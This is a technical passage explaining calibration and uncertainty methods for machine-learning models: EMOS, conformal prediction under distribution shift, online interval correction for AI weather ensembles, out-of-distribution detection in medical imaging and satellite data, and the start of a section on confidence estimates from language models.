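The numbers a and b correct the bias, and c and d correct the spread. Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 25°C and a variance of 1, but recent forecasts were 1°C too warm and, after removing that bias, their errors had twice the variance that the ensemble implied. With a = −1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 2, the corrected forecast has a mean of 24°C and a standard deviation of 1.4°C. If the spread contains no information about the error, the fitted d is near zero and c provides a constant variance.

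Asch and colleagues used EMOS as a baseline for their weather correction. They fitted it at each grid point to the most recent 30 days of forecasts with known outcomes, choosing the parameters that gave the lowest CRPS. Rainfall needs a different distribution because it is often exactly zero and occasionally very large, so they used an extreme-value distribution and counted everything below zero as no rain.

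The weakness of EMOS is that it assumes normally distributed errors. If large errors are more common than this assumption implies, its 99% intervals will be too narrow even when the variance is correct.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction assumes no shape. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside n cases that played no part in training the model f.
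2. Compute the absolute error |y − f(x)| for each of them.
3. Find the k-th smallest error, q, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the acceptable share of misses.
4. For every new input x, give the interval f(x) ± q.

With 99 calibration errors and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2.3°C, a forecast of 20°C becomes an interval from 17.7°C to 22.3°C.

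The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but it may not hold when the calibration cases are from last year and the new case is from this year.

To prove coverage, we rank the new case's error together with the 99 calibration errors, 100 in all. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most the 90th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. In general, this probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

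The proof doesn't depend on the model's quality. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration cases, so its intervals are wide. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases, and a 99% target requires at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the only interval with a guarantee is infinitely wide.

A fixed half-width is the same on calm and stormy days, which wastes width on the calm ones. But the proof works for any score that one computes in the same way for every case, so developers can choose scores that let the width vary:

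- They can divide each error by the model's own uncertainty u(x). The interval is then f(x) ± q·u(x). *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) does this for physics simulations, with Monte Carlo dropout supplying u(x). Since q sets the overall scale, u(x) only has to be larger where errors are larger.
- In conformalized quantile regression, the model predicts a lower and an upper percentile, and the score is how far the outcome lies outside them, counted as negative if it lies inside. Adding q to both ends widens or narrows the interval.
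- For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. The output is a set of classes instead of an interval. If q is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

All of these methods treat the calibration labels as correct. When experts disagree about the labels, a variant called Monte Carlo conformal prediction draws labels at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) applies it to galaxies whose type is ambiguous.

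### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over all possible calibration sets, but a laboratory has only one. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) shows that, for independent cases without ties, the coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With 99 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so about 15% of laboratories would get coverage below 87%. With 999 cases, it is just under 1 point.

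The 90% coverage is also an average over new cases, which can hide poor coverage in a subgroup. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, built prediction sets for photographs of seven skin conditions, using a small image network and 500 calibration images. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage for six of the seven classes, including melanoma, fell below it. Only ordinary moles, the most common class, had coverage above the target.

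Even a perfect model would show uneven coverage when results are grouped by true class, because that class is known only afterwards. The unevenness still matters to someone who has melanoma. Computing a separate q for each class, from calibration images of that class, fixes this by guaranteeing coverage within each class. Mehrtens and colleagues object that this requires a separate calibration set for every class and every combination of patient attributes, and that so much data might be more useful for training. For a rare cancer, even the hundred or so images needed to bring the standard deviation down to 3 points may be hard to find.

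When a model predicts a whole field, a good average can hide poor results for individual objects. In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 300 car shapes to replace slow airflow simulations, then used another 100 shapes to calibrate 90% intervals for surface air pressure. Across 50 test cars, the intervals contained the pressure at 90% of all surface points, but on 19 of the cars they did so at less than 90% of points.

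If coverage varies from car to car around 90%, about half the cars will be below 90%, so the size of the shortfall matters more than how many cars fall short. When the interval widths varied with the predicted local error, one car in twenty had coverage below about 85%. Calibrating by car instead of by point reduced the number of cars below 90% to four and made the intervals 13% wider.

Stent and Boullé provide a formal guarantee for each simulation. They start with a band whose width follows a second network's estimate of the local error. For each calibration simulation, they compute the factor needed to scale the band so that it covers a chosen share of the points, such as 95%. They then scale the band for each new simulation by the k-th smallest of these factors, where k depends on the target probability. With a 90% target, the band around a new simulation covers at least 95% of its points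 with a probability of at least 90%. Covering every point would require a band wide enough for the worst location, which can make it too wide to be useful.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Mehrtens and colleagues also tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They trained tumour detectors on tissue slides from three clinics and calibrated them there. Coverage met the target on new images from those clinics but fell short on images from two other clinics. It also fell short when they kept the original clinics but changed the share of images with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

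Even mild shifts can break the guarantee. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that coverage fell below the target even on a set of photographs designed to match the original test set as closely as possible. For foundation models, coverage under shift depends on how the prediction sets are built. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), a method called APS kept or nearly kept its coverage under every shift tested, while RAPS, a variant that penalizes large sets, lost coverage with several models. APS presumably did better because its larger sets left more room for error.

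If the new population is known, reweighting the calibration cases can restore coverage. Each calibration case gets the weight w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x), the ratio of how common such inputs are in the new population to how common they were in the calibration set. The half-width is then the smallest q for which

Σ w_i · 1{e_i ≤ q} ≥ (1 − α)(Σ w_i + w_new)

Here e_i is the error of calibration case i, and w_new is the weight of the new case. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration days are calm, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 2°C, and 100 are stormy, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 10°C. The ordinary 90% half-width is about 2°C. If half of the days in the new climate are stormy, this half-width covers only 59% of all days there. Weighting calm days by 0.56 and stormy days by 5 raises the half-width to about 8°C and restores 90% coverage.

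Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. By a common formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 weighted days in this example are equivalent to only about 360 unweighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that the mix of calm and stormy days changes but the errors on each kind of day do not. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend weighting cases by diagnosis when a hospital knows from past records how common each disease is. Weights based on whole images are much harder to estimate, and reweighting cannot help with a kind of image that the calibration set does not contain.

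If the ratio is unknown, one can still bound the loss. Let d be the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. "The interval contains the outcome" is one such event, so coverage is at least

1 − α − d

In the weather example, d is 0.4, so the lower bound on coverage is 50%, and the actual coverage is 59%. If at most 5% of new patients are of a kind not in the calibration set and the rest are distributed as before, coverage stays at 85% or above. For images from two different scanners, d may be close to 1, because a computer can often tell the scanners apart almost perfectly. The bound is then useless, even if the model makes the same errors on both.

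### Updating the interval after every outcome

In weather forecasting the truth arrives a few days after each forecast, so forecasters can keep adjusting. In the simplest online method, they add a padding c to both ends of the interval and update it after each outcome:

c ← c + η(miss − α)

"Miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. At a 90% target, a miss raises c by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so one miss offsets nine hits. Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives

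average miss rate = α + (final c − initial c) / (ηT)

The padding cannot grow without limit, because once the interval covers every possible temperature, there are no more misses and c falls. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, for any sequence of temperatures, exchangeable or not.

The outcome of a five-day forecast can only affect forecasts issued five days later. Asch and colleagues prove that with a delay of τ steps, a step size of η and outcomes within a range b, the average miss rate over T forecasts differs from α by at most (b + τη)/(ηT). For a range of 40°C, a step size of 0.5°C and a delay of five days, that is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts. Convergence is usually much faster than this worst case. A larger step size speeds it up but makes the intervals fluctuate more.

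This guarantee covers only the long-run average. A forecaster who issued an interval from −100°C to 100°C nine days out of ten, and an interval that could not contain the temperature on the tenth, would have exactly 90% coverage. The method therefore needs a reasonable forecast to start from and a check on width or CRPS.

### Online correction of three weather models

Asch and colleagues applied online correction to temperature and rainfall forecasts from 2022 to 2024. The forecasts came from GenCast (52 to 56 ensemble members), NeuralGCM (51 members) and AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble model (25 members). They corrected each combination of grid point, variable, lead time and coverage level separately, using errors from the previous year. They adjusted percentiles instead of degrees so that one step size, 0.01, suited both the tropics and Siberia.

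Coverage improved at the vast majority of grid points, and the method worked at lead times from 1 to 15 days. Global average coverage was within 1 percentage point of the target after a few days and within 0.1 points after about a month. Some of the largest gains were for NeuralGCM's rainfall forecasts over the Sahara and GenCast's temperature forecasts over the Andes and India. EMOS generally improved calibration too, but by less. The comparison is somewhat unfair because EMOS had 30 days of data instead of a year, and Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned version could be more competitive.

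The uncorrected intervals also make the models look more overconfident than they are, because small ensembles reduce coverage. Even if the members come from exactly the right distribution, the usual way of interpolating the 5th and 95th percentiles gives about 83% coverage with 25 members and about 87% with 51, rather than the nominal 90%. Part of the correction therefore makes up for small ensembles.

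Asch and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to extremes, which they define as days when the actual value was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Coverage on extremely hot days improved but stayed below the target on average, and coverage for extreme rainfall improved only marginally. Selecting days by their outcome lowers coverage for any forecast, but the method also has limits. It moves the two ends of the interval by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it cannot correct a bias such as underestimating heat. Most updates also come from ordinary days, so the adjustment mainly reflects errors on those days.

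Coverage stays above the target in dry places, such as parts of Antarctica, where the forecast and the outcome are both zero, because the interval can't shrink any further. Correcting each place separately also loses the information in GenCast's original ensemble about how places vary together. ERA5 served as the truth for everything except NeuralGCM's rainfall, so the intervals do not account for ERA5's errors. The fine-tuning data for AIFS-ENS included weather from 2021 to 2023, which may make its uncorrected forecasts look better than they would in real use.

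### Seven methods on galaxies

AION-1 is a foundation model for astronomy that turns a galaxy's images, brightness measurements and spectrum into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. *AION-1* (2025) recommends that users leave the model unchanged, train a small network on the embeddings, and calibrate with galaxies like those they intend to study.

Tame-Narvaez, Ćiprijanović and Trivedi (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, followed this procedure to compare seven ways of producing 90% intervals. They estimated each galaxy's redshift, stellar mass, age, metallicity (its content of elements heavier than helium) and star formation rate. They used 34,844 galaxies for training, 14,934 for calibration and 11,362 for testing. Two of the methods, listed together in the table as local calibration, give more weight to calibration galaxies that resemble the new galaxy. The interval widths are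 in logarithmic units.

| Method | Coverage across the five properties (%) | Width, stellar mass | Width, metallicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split conformal | 89.1–90.1 | 0.594 | 1.791 |
| Split conformal, scaled by predicted error | 88.4–90.8 | 0.558 | 1.617 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 88.9–90.8 | 0.667 | 1.571 |
| Local calibration (four versions) | 87.9–92.6 | 0.554–0.575 | 1.523–1.695 |
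| Deep ensemble | 11.7–38.1 | 0.060 | 0.217 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 56.7–99.8 | 2.173 | 0.757 |

Plain split conformal prediction stayed within 1 point of the target on all five properties, and most of the other conformal results were about as close. The largest deviation was 2.6 points, for one version of local calibration. With this many galaxies, chance would rarely cause a deviation above about 0.7 points, so either the test galaxies differed slightly from the calibration galaxies or some methods did not work exactly as intended.

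The deep ensemble and dropout failed badly, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The ensemble's networks had no noise term, so its intervals left out the randomness in the data. Tame-Narvaez and colleagues tested dropout on a network trained without it. Neither method used the 14,934 calibration galaxies, although a user could have divided the errors by the ensemble's spread and applied conformal prediction to the result. The study is therefore good evidence that disagreement between predictions makes a poor interval without correction, but it does little to rule out ensembles as a starting point.

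Tame-Narvaez and colleagues also report coverage for the 10% of galaxies with the largest errors. Plain split conformal covered almost none of them, as expected, because 90% intervals of fixed width miss the cases with the largest errors. The interval widths in the table are more informative. Letting the width vary between galaxies made the intervals up to 7% narrower for stellar mass and up to 15% narrower for metallicity, a useful but modest gain. The reference values come from a model fitted to each galaxy's light, so the intervals describe agreement with that model and don't include the model's own error.

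### Prediction sets for medical images

Huang and Razavian built conformal sets on the same medical image models they had used to test temperature scaling, and the sets reached the target coverage in every case. A better pretrained model often made the sets smaller, but better-calibrated probabilities did not. Models pretrained on tissue slides or chest X-rays gave much smaller sets than general image models, while pretraining on retina photographs reduced their size only slightly.

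*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on three eye diseases: diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. The test used more than 242,000 retina photographs from 32 datasets and three versions of a pretrained image model with a newly trained output layer. When the target was 90%, conformal sets contained the right answer in 86–95% of cases, compared with 0–37% for uncorrected sets.

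The uncorrected figures make the improvement look larger than it is. One model's glaucoma results imply that its top answer was right at least 77% of the time, so giving only that answer would have achieved far better coverage than the uncorrected sets. Those sets must often have been empty, probably because they included an answer only if the model was very confident in it.

Jebeli and colleagues drew the calibration images at random from the same pool as the test images, so the proof practically ensures coverage near 90% for any model. Most published tests of conformal prediction share this design, so good average coverage in them mainly shows that the code works. Harder questions are how large the prediction sets are and whether coverage holds for each patient group and at a new hospital. Jebeli and colleagues did not systematically evaluate set size or coverage in subgroups.

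A guarantee that holds for any model is attractive because no other method they tested worked consistently. Test-time augmentation cut one model's ECE on glaucoma from 17% to 6%, but raised it on diabetic retinopathy from 4.5% to 6.3%. In all nine combinations of disease and model, the spread of an ensemble of five output layers was worse than the model's plain confidence at picking out wrong answers.

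### Can a valid interval be useless?

Mehrtens and colleagues argue that conformal sets have little practical value when there are only a few classes. With two classes, the set can contain "tumour", "no tumour" or both. A 90% coverage rate could mean that 80% of patients get a single correct answer, 10% get both answers and 10% get a single wrong one. It could also mean that 90% get both answers and 10% get a single wrong one, so that every definite answer is wrong. When Mehrtens and colleagues merged their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most of the sets were uninformative.

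The example also shows why nobody should assume a one-answer set is 90% reliable. A hospital that wants to act only on confident answers should choose a confidence threshold and measure the error rate above it, which also requires held-out cases.

A large prediction set accurately shows that the model cannot tell the classes apart, and forcing it to give one answer would hide the problem. This is a reason to choose a better model or order another test, but it doesn't make the set useful to a doctor. Developers should therefore always report the size of the sets along with their coverage.

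The case for wide intervals is stronger in engineering, where a more expensive check is usually available. Jia and colleagues suggest prioritizing full airflow simulations for cars whose drag target lies inside the predicted interval, because the fast model can't settle whether they meet it, and for cars with especially wide intervals. In *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces*, Patel and Tewari (2026) use conformal sets to choose designs that perform well even in the worst case the sets allow. An interval that is too wide leads to unnecessary simulations or overly cautious designs, which cost money but are not dangerous. Jia and colleagues warn, however, that the guarantee may not hold for a car unlike those in the calibration set, and that such a car still needs the full simulation.

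Intervals that are wrong where it matters are a more serious problem, which is clearest with rare events. The road crew that should act at a 0.4% chance of disruption needs an upper limit that snowfall exceeds only 0.4% of the time. Split conformal prediction can set this limit with as few as 249 past forecasts, but the limit then depends entirely on the single largest error among them. With 249, there is about a one in seven chance that snowfall will exceed the limit more than twice as often as intended, even if the climate stays the same. Several thousand past forecasts would make the limit much more dependable, but a crew with only a few winters of forecasts won't have that many, and its calibration set may not include any snowfall close to a record.

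## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Corrections fitted to held-out cases depend on new cases resembling them, and can't be used to identify a case that doesn't. Developers can compute a separate familiarity score, which measures how close an input is to the training data. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a user can check it before relying on the prediction.

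### Why a model can be confident on an unfamiliar input

In an example from Vanderbilt Health, a US academic medical centre, a network trained to tell African mammals apart may confidently label a South American jaguar a leopard.

This happens because a classifier's confidence usually depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. The network first turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and then computes probabilities from them. With two classes and a single feature f, the probability of the first class might be

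p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5f))

If f, an image's signed distance from the decision boundary, lies between −2 and 2 for all the training images, the model's confidence on them never exceeds 95%. A new image with f = 6 gets 99.99%, even though it is far outside that range. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an image's distance from the boundary and its distance from the training data. A familiarity score measures the second.

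With a foundation model, it also matters which training data the input is unlike. The pretrained encoder learned from the pretraining data, while the small network added for a specific task learned from a much smaller labelled set. A slide of bladder cancer may resemble many slides used to pretrain a pathology encoder but none of those used to train a lung cancer classifier on top of it. The encoder's features may then be reliable, but none of the classifier's possible outputs is correct. If the input is also unlike the pretraining data, the features may be unreliable too.

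### Distance and density scores

The simplest score is the distance from the new input's features to those of the nearest training example. Storing every example takes a lot of memory, so developers often group the examples into clusters and keep only the centres.

Ordinary distance treats all features alike. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 in the training data and another has a standard deviation of 1, a departure of 5 from the mean is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second. The Mahalanobis distance d accounts for this:

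d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features, μ is its training mean and Σ is its covariance matrix. If the two features are uncorrelated, d is 0.5 for the first departure and 5 for the second. If they are correlated, d is also large for combinations of feature values that break the usual pattern.

If the training data contain several classes, a detector can compute an input's distance to each class and use the smallest. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) does this for tissue slides from drug-safety studies, where a model has to recognize known kinds of damage and flag new ones. It sets a separate cutoff for each class so that at least 95% of that class's familiar examples pass. A single cutoff would tend to be too strict for a varied class and too lenient for a uniform one.

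Density models estimate the probability density p(f) of an input's features f under the training distribution and use −log p(f) as the score. If the model is a single normal distribution, this score ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Mixtures of normal distributions and neural density models can fit feature distributions with more complicated shapes.

An input can have a high density without being typical. In a normal distribution with 768 independent features of standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all examples lie about 28 units from it. An input at the centre would get the best possible score without resembling any training example.

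### Last-layer variance

Many networks end by multiplying the features by a list of weights w and adding up the results. For such a model, let F be a table with one row of features per training example. The last-layer score is

u = fᵀ(FᵀF + λI)⁻¹f

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that makes the inverse possible even if some combinations of features never vary in training.

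*Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) derives this kind of score from how much worse the model would fit its training data if a prediction were forced to change. If the training loss is half the sum of squared errors and λ is negligible, changing the prediction by δ raises the loss by at least δ²/(2u). When many training examples constrain the prediction, even a small change raises the loss sharply, so u is small. Multiplying u by the noise variance gives the epistemic variance under a last-layer Laplace approximation.

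Suppose a model has two features. Fifty training examples have the values (1, 1), another fifty have (−1, −1), and λ is 1. Then

FᵀF + λI = [[101, 100], [100, 101]]

(FᵀF + λI)⁻¹ = [[101, −100], [−100, 101]] / 201

For a new input with features (1, 1), the score is

u = (101 − 100 − 100 + 101) / 201 ≈ 0.01

For (1, −1), it is

u = (101 + 100 + 100 + 101) / 201 = 2

Each of the second input's two features has a value that is common in training, but the two values never occur together there. Its score is about 200 times that of the first input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction's epistemic standard deviation is 0.05 for the first input and 0.71 for the second.

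An input whose features are all zero gets u = 0, so it appears completely familiar. The formula also does not use the training answers, so u stays low for familiar kinds of cases even when the model fits them badly.

### From a score to an expected error

A chemist can't tell from a score of 2 how wrong the predicted force on an atom is likely to be. Scores can be scaled to match the errors on a calibration set, but multiplying them all by the same constant leaves the ranking of the atoms unchanged. Ho and colleagues instead let the multiplier depend on each atom's surroundings, an approach referred to here as locally adjusted calibration.

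They tested it on MACE-MP-0, a universal interatomic potential. A small network takes the model's features for an atom's surroundings X and outputs a multiplier q(X). The expected error is q(X)·σ(X), where σ(X) is the last-layer uncertainty of the force. They train the small network on calibration cases to minimize

Σ w_i |q(X_i)·σ(X_i) − e_i|

where e_i is the actual force error and the weights w_i give more importance to large errors. Suppose two kinds of atom both have a σ of 0.1, but their typical errors are 0.05 and 0.3 eV/Å. The network then learns multipliers of about 0.5 and 3. This method gives up the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction in exchange for a better match between expected and actual errors.

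On lithium chloride, with 10% of the structures used for calibration, the raw score had a rank correlation of 0.386 with the actual error. Separate constants for four groups of atoms raised the correlation to 0.420, and local adjustment raised it to 0.589.

Ho and colleagues next calibrated on catalyst surfaces without platinum and tested on surfaces that contained it. Local adjustment raised the correlation from 0.347 to 0.677, almost as high as the 0.688 on surfaces without platinum. However, platinum was new only to the calibration network, because MACE-MP-0's training data include it. The result shows that the adjustment can transfer to an element missing from the calibration set, but not that it works for materials unlike anything in the pretraining data.

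They also simulated a catalyst, calibrated on the first three quarters of the simulation, and checked one frame every 4 picoseconds in the rest against a quantum-mechanical calculation. The task was to pick the frame with the largest force error from each group of consecutive frames.

| Frames in each group | Correct by guessing | Correct with raw score | Correct with local adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
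| 3 | 33% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 50% |

The raw score did no better than guessing, so using it to choose frames for further training would have wasted a lot of computation. However, the percentages are consistent with a total of only about 30 frames, and the calibration and test frames came from the same simulation.

A harder test used 2,000 molecules from the Open Molecules 2025 dataset, whose reference forces came from a different quantum-mechanical method than MACE-MP-0's training data. The raw scores were nearly the same for most atoms and predicted the errors poorly. Of the methods tested, local adjustment gave the best correlation with the errors, and 25 to 50 molecules were enough to fit it. Its gains were modest on data similar to the pretraining set. Because Ho and colleagues measured errors against these reference forces, the expected errors include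 the gap between the two quantum-mechanical methods, which is part of the reference error.

The adjustment itself takes almost no time. But in the lithium chloride test, computing the raw last-layer scores raised the running time more than fiftyfold, from 0.018 seconds for predicting the forces alone to 0.98 seconds.

### SHRUG-FM: satellite images of burn scars

*SHRUG-FM* (Cohrs, Osika and colleagues, 2025) combines three signals for models that read satellite images: the distance between a new image and the pretraining images in raw pixels, the same distance in the encoder's features, and the uncertainty of the network added for the task. The two distances may disagree, because an image could have ordinary colours but unusual features.

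The encoder learned from images of about 250,000 locations around the world. Cohrs and colleagues grouped these images into 15 clusters and computed each new image's distance to the nearest centre. They also computed the nearest centroid distance deficit (NCDD):

NCDD = D_others − 14·D_nearest

D_others is the sum of the distances to the other 14 centres. The value is high if one cluster is much closer than the rest and near zero if the image is about equally far from all of them.

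The task was to mark burnt land in 804 images of US wildfires. Cohrs and colleagues used an ensemble of added networks to estimate the task uncertainty, then averaged it over the area the model marked as burnt. They discarded images, starting with the most suspicious, and measured the risk on the rest. The table also includes the land's elevation and a classifier that combines signals. Lower values are better in both columns.

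| Score used to discard images | Area under risk-coverage curve | Risk with half the images kept |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cluster, pixels | 0.525 | 0.593 |
| Distance to nearest cluster, features | 0.531 | 0.494 |
| Low NCDD, features | 0.387 | 0.354 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.346 | 0.198 |
| Low elevation | 0.323 | 0.331 |
| Combined classifier | 0.211 | 0.133 |

Simple distance to the pretraining data predicted errors poorly. Ensemble variance did much better, but it missed images where the model had wrongly detected no burnt land, because it was averaged over the area marked as burnt and these images had none. Elevation did better than either over the whole curve, without using the model. The combined classifier did best, which supports using several signals, though this result comes from one task in one country.

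To find out where the model fails, Cohrs and colleagues matched the images with HydroATLAS, a database of the world's river basins. Predictions were worse in places with low elevation, little pasture and large rivers. Many of the poor predictions were in the southeastern United States, where the pretraining set has few images.

The obvious explanation is that the encoder needs more images from the Southeast, but burn scars may also be harder to see on low, wet land. Pretraining again with more of these images would help separate the two explanations. The NCDD evidence is also inconsistent, because the text links high values to poor predictions, while the comparison in the table discards images with low values first, which is the order the formula suggests.

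### Cancer slides from outside the model's scope

Zhang and colleagues tested a system called TRUECAM on classifiers that distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. TRUECAM limits how much the network's layers can distort distances, to keep the features of dissimilar slides apart. A final layer based on a Gaussian process gives a variance that grows with distance from the training data.

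TRUECAM's ability to detect slides outside its scope was tested by adding slides from 631 patients with bladder, adrenal, uterine or eye cancer. A lung cancer classifier cannot give a correct answer for any of these patients. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing their slides from lung cancer slides with each of two pathology foundation models.

| Encoder | Score based on class probabilities | Score based on distance to training data |
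|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.882 | 0.967 |
| CONCH | 0.750 | 0.984 |

The order was reversed for Inception-v3, an older and more specialized network, where class probabilities gave the best result (0.949). Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the foundation models' better features, which make distances more meaningful.

Without such detection, conformal prediction sets from the Inception-v3 classifier contained the right answer only 48% of the time when half the patients had other cancers, far below the 95% target. A figure close to this would be expected if coverage was on target for the lung cancer patients and zero for everyone else.

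When foreign slides are rare, a detector can reject many valid slides for each foreign one it catches. With Inception-v3, catching 99% of foreign slides meant rejecting 39% of valid ones. A laboratory with 1,000 lung cancer slides and 10 misfiled ones would have to send about 390 valid slides to a pathologist to catch nearly all of the 10. The foundation models had a better trade-off, but in one set of tests the chosen cutoffs still rejected 20% of valid slides with UNI and 13% with CONCH. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a cutoff chosen on known kinds of foreign slide could miss unexpected kinds.

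They tested transfer between sites by training Inception-v3 on one US collection and applying it to another. Rejecting the least familiar slides made the model more accurate on the rest, although they could not identify what differed between the collections. They trained the foundation-model classifiers separately on each collection, so those results cover new cancer types but not new hospitals. According to a Chinese news report, *解决AI误诊隐患！新型框架让病理智能判读更靠谱* (张, 2026), the version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026 adds clinical slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and tests on breast, brain and kidney cancers.

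Features that are good for detecting foreign slides may still give poor predictions on them. *PRISM* (2026) trained classifiers on one set of tissue images and tested them on another. UNI's AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.59 in four such transfers, where guessing gives 0.5. CLIP, a model pretrained on ordinary pictures and captions, did better in all four. These tests were severe because the tissue changed, and sometimes the meaning of the labels did too.

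Other medical studies disagree about which signal works best. In *CheXmask-U* (2025), models outline organs on chest X-rays, and the spread of their sampled outlines detected unfamiliar images better than an anomaly detector on their internal features, with an AUROC of 0.98 versus 0.93 for one model and 0.93 versus 0.89 for another. For lung tumours on CT scans, *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation* (2025) notes that confidence scores often fail because the model can be confidently wrong. It trains a detector on features from both familiar and unfamiliar scans, including scans showing blood clots and Covid-19 inflammation. A follow-up, *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025), reports encouraging results on two datasets that were not used to train the detector.

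### Where familiarity scores fail

Outside users often cannot measure how far an input is from the pretraining data because they don't have that data. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* describes UNI's pretraining set as more than 100 million images from over 100,000 slides, covering 20 major tissue types. A hospital can learn from this description that the set includes lung tissue, but not whether it includes slides from the hospital's model of scanner. The last-layer score offers a partial solution. For a model with 768 features, FᵀF has about 590,000 entries regardless of the number of training examples, so a developer could publish this matrix and keep the images private.

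Access to the data would not help if the encoder gives a new object nearly the same features as a familiar one. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that was shown an artificial X-ray of an apple inside a human chest and interpreted the apple as a prosthesis. Its developers conclude that no confidence signal can fully remove this problem, although the model's signal did mark one of Wilhelm Röntgen's 1890s X-rays of a hand as unfamiliar. A score computed from the raw image might catch some objects that the encoder confuses, but the burn-scar results show that pixel distances can be only weakly related to errors.

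A model can also make a correct prediction on an unfamiliar input. A new scanner may change the colours of every slide without changing any diagnosis, and a sensitive score would then flag them all. The AUROC values for TRUECAM don't measure this problem, because every answer about a foreign cancer was necessarily wrong, so detecting unfamiliar slides was the same task as detecting wrong answers. These tasks differ for a new scanner or hospital, so the cutoff for declining to answer should come from labelled local cases that show how often flagged predictions are wrong.

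## Confidence estimates from language models

The weights and training data of the leading language models are usually private, so outside users can't compute most familiarity scores for them. Researchers can use four other signals: the probabilities a model gives to its own words, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, the confidence it states when asked and, where the weights are available, its internal activations.

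### Why text is harder than a number

A classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of labels. A language model has no such list. Kang and colleagues point out that the possible answers are practically unlimited, and that the model computes a new distribution for every token (a word or part of a word) instead of one for the whole answer. The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product over its tokens:

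p(y | x) = Π p(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

The product of an answer's token probabilities falls as the answer gets longer. If the model gives every token a probability of 90%, a five-token answer has a probability of 59% and a 20-token answer 12%, even if the longer one only puts the same fact into a full sentence. Developers can instead take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 90% for both answers. But the mean can stay high even when one important token is doubtful. If 19 tokens have a probability of 99% and the digit that sets a drug's dose has 30%, the geometric mean is still 93%.

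Several wordings can also have the same meaning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the first, 35% to the second and 25% to "5 cents". It then assigns 75% to the answer of 10 cents, although no single wording has more than 40%.

A language model's most probable answer can still be wrong. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Language models first learn to predict text, so they can assign a higher probability to a mistake that people often write down than to the correct answer.

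### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with the problem of wording. A simple version works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, letting it choose its tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model usually makes this judgement.
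3. Compute the entropy, where p_k is the share of answers in group k:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose a researcher asks ten times which enzyme a drug blocks. Six answers name one enzyme, three name another and one names a third. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Without grouping answers by meaning, ten wordings of one answer would also give 2.30 nats.

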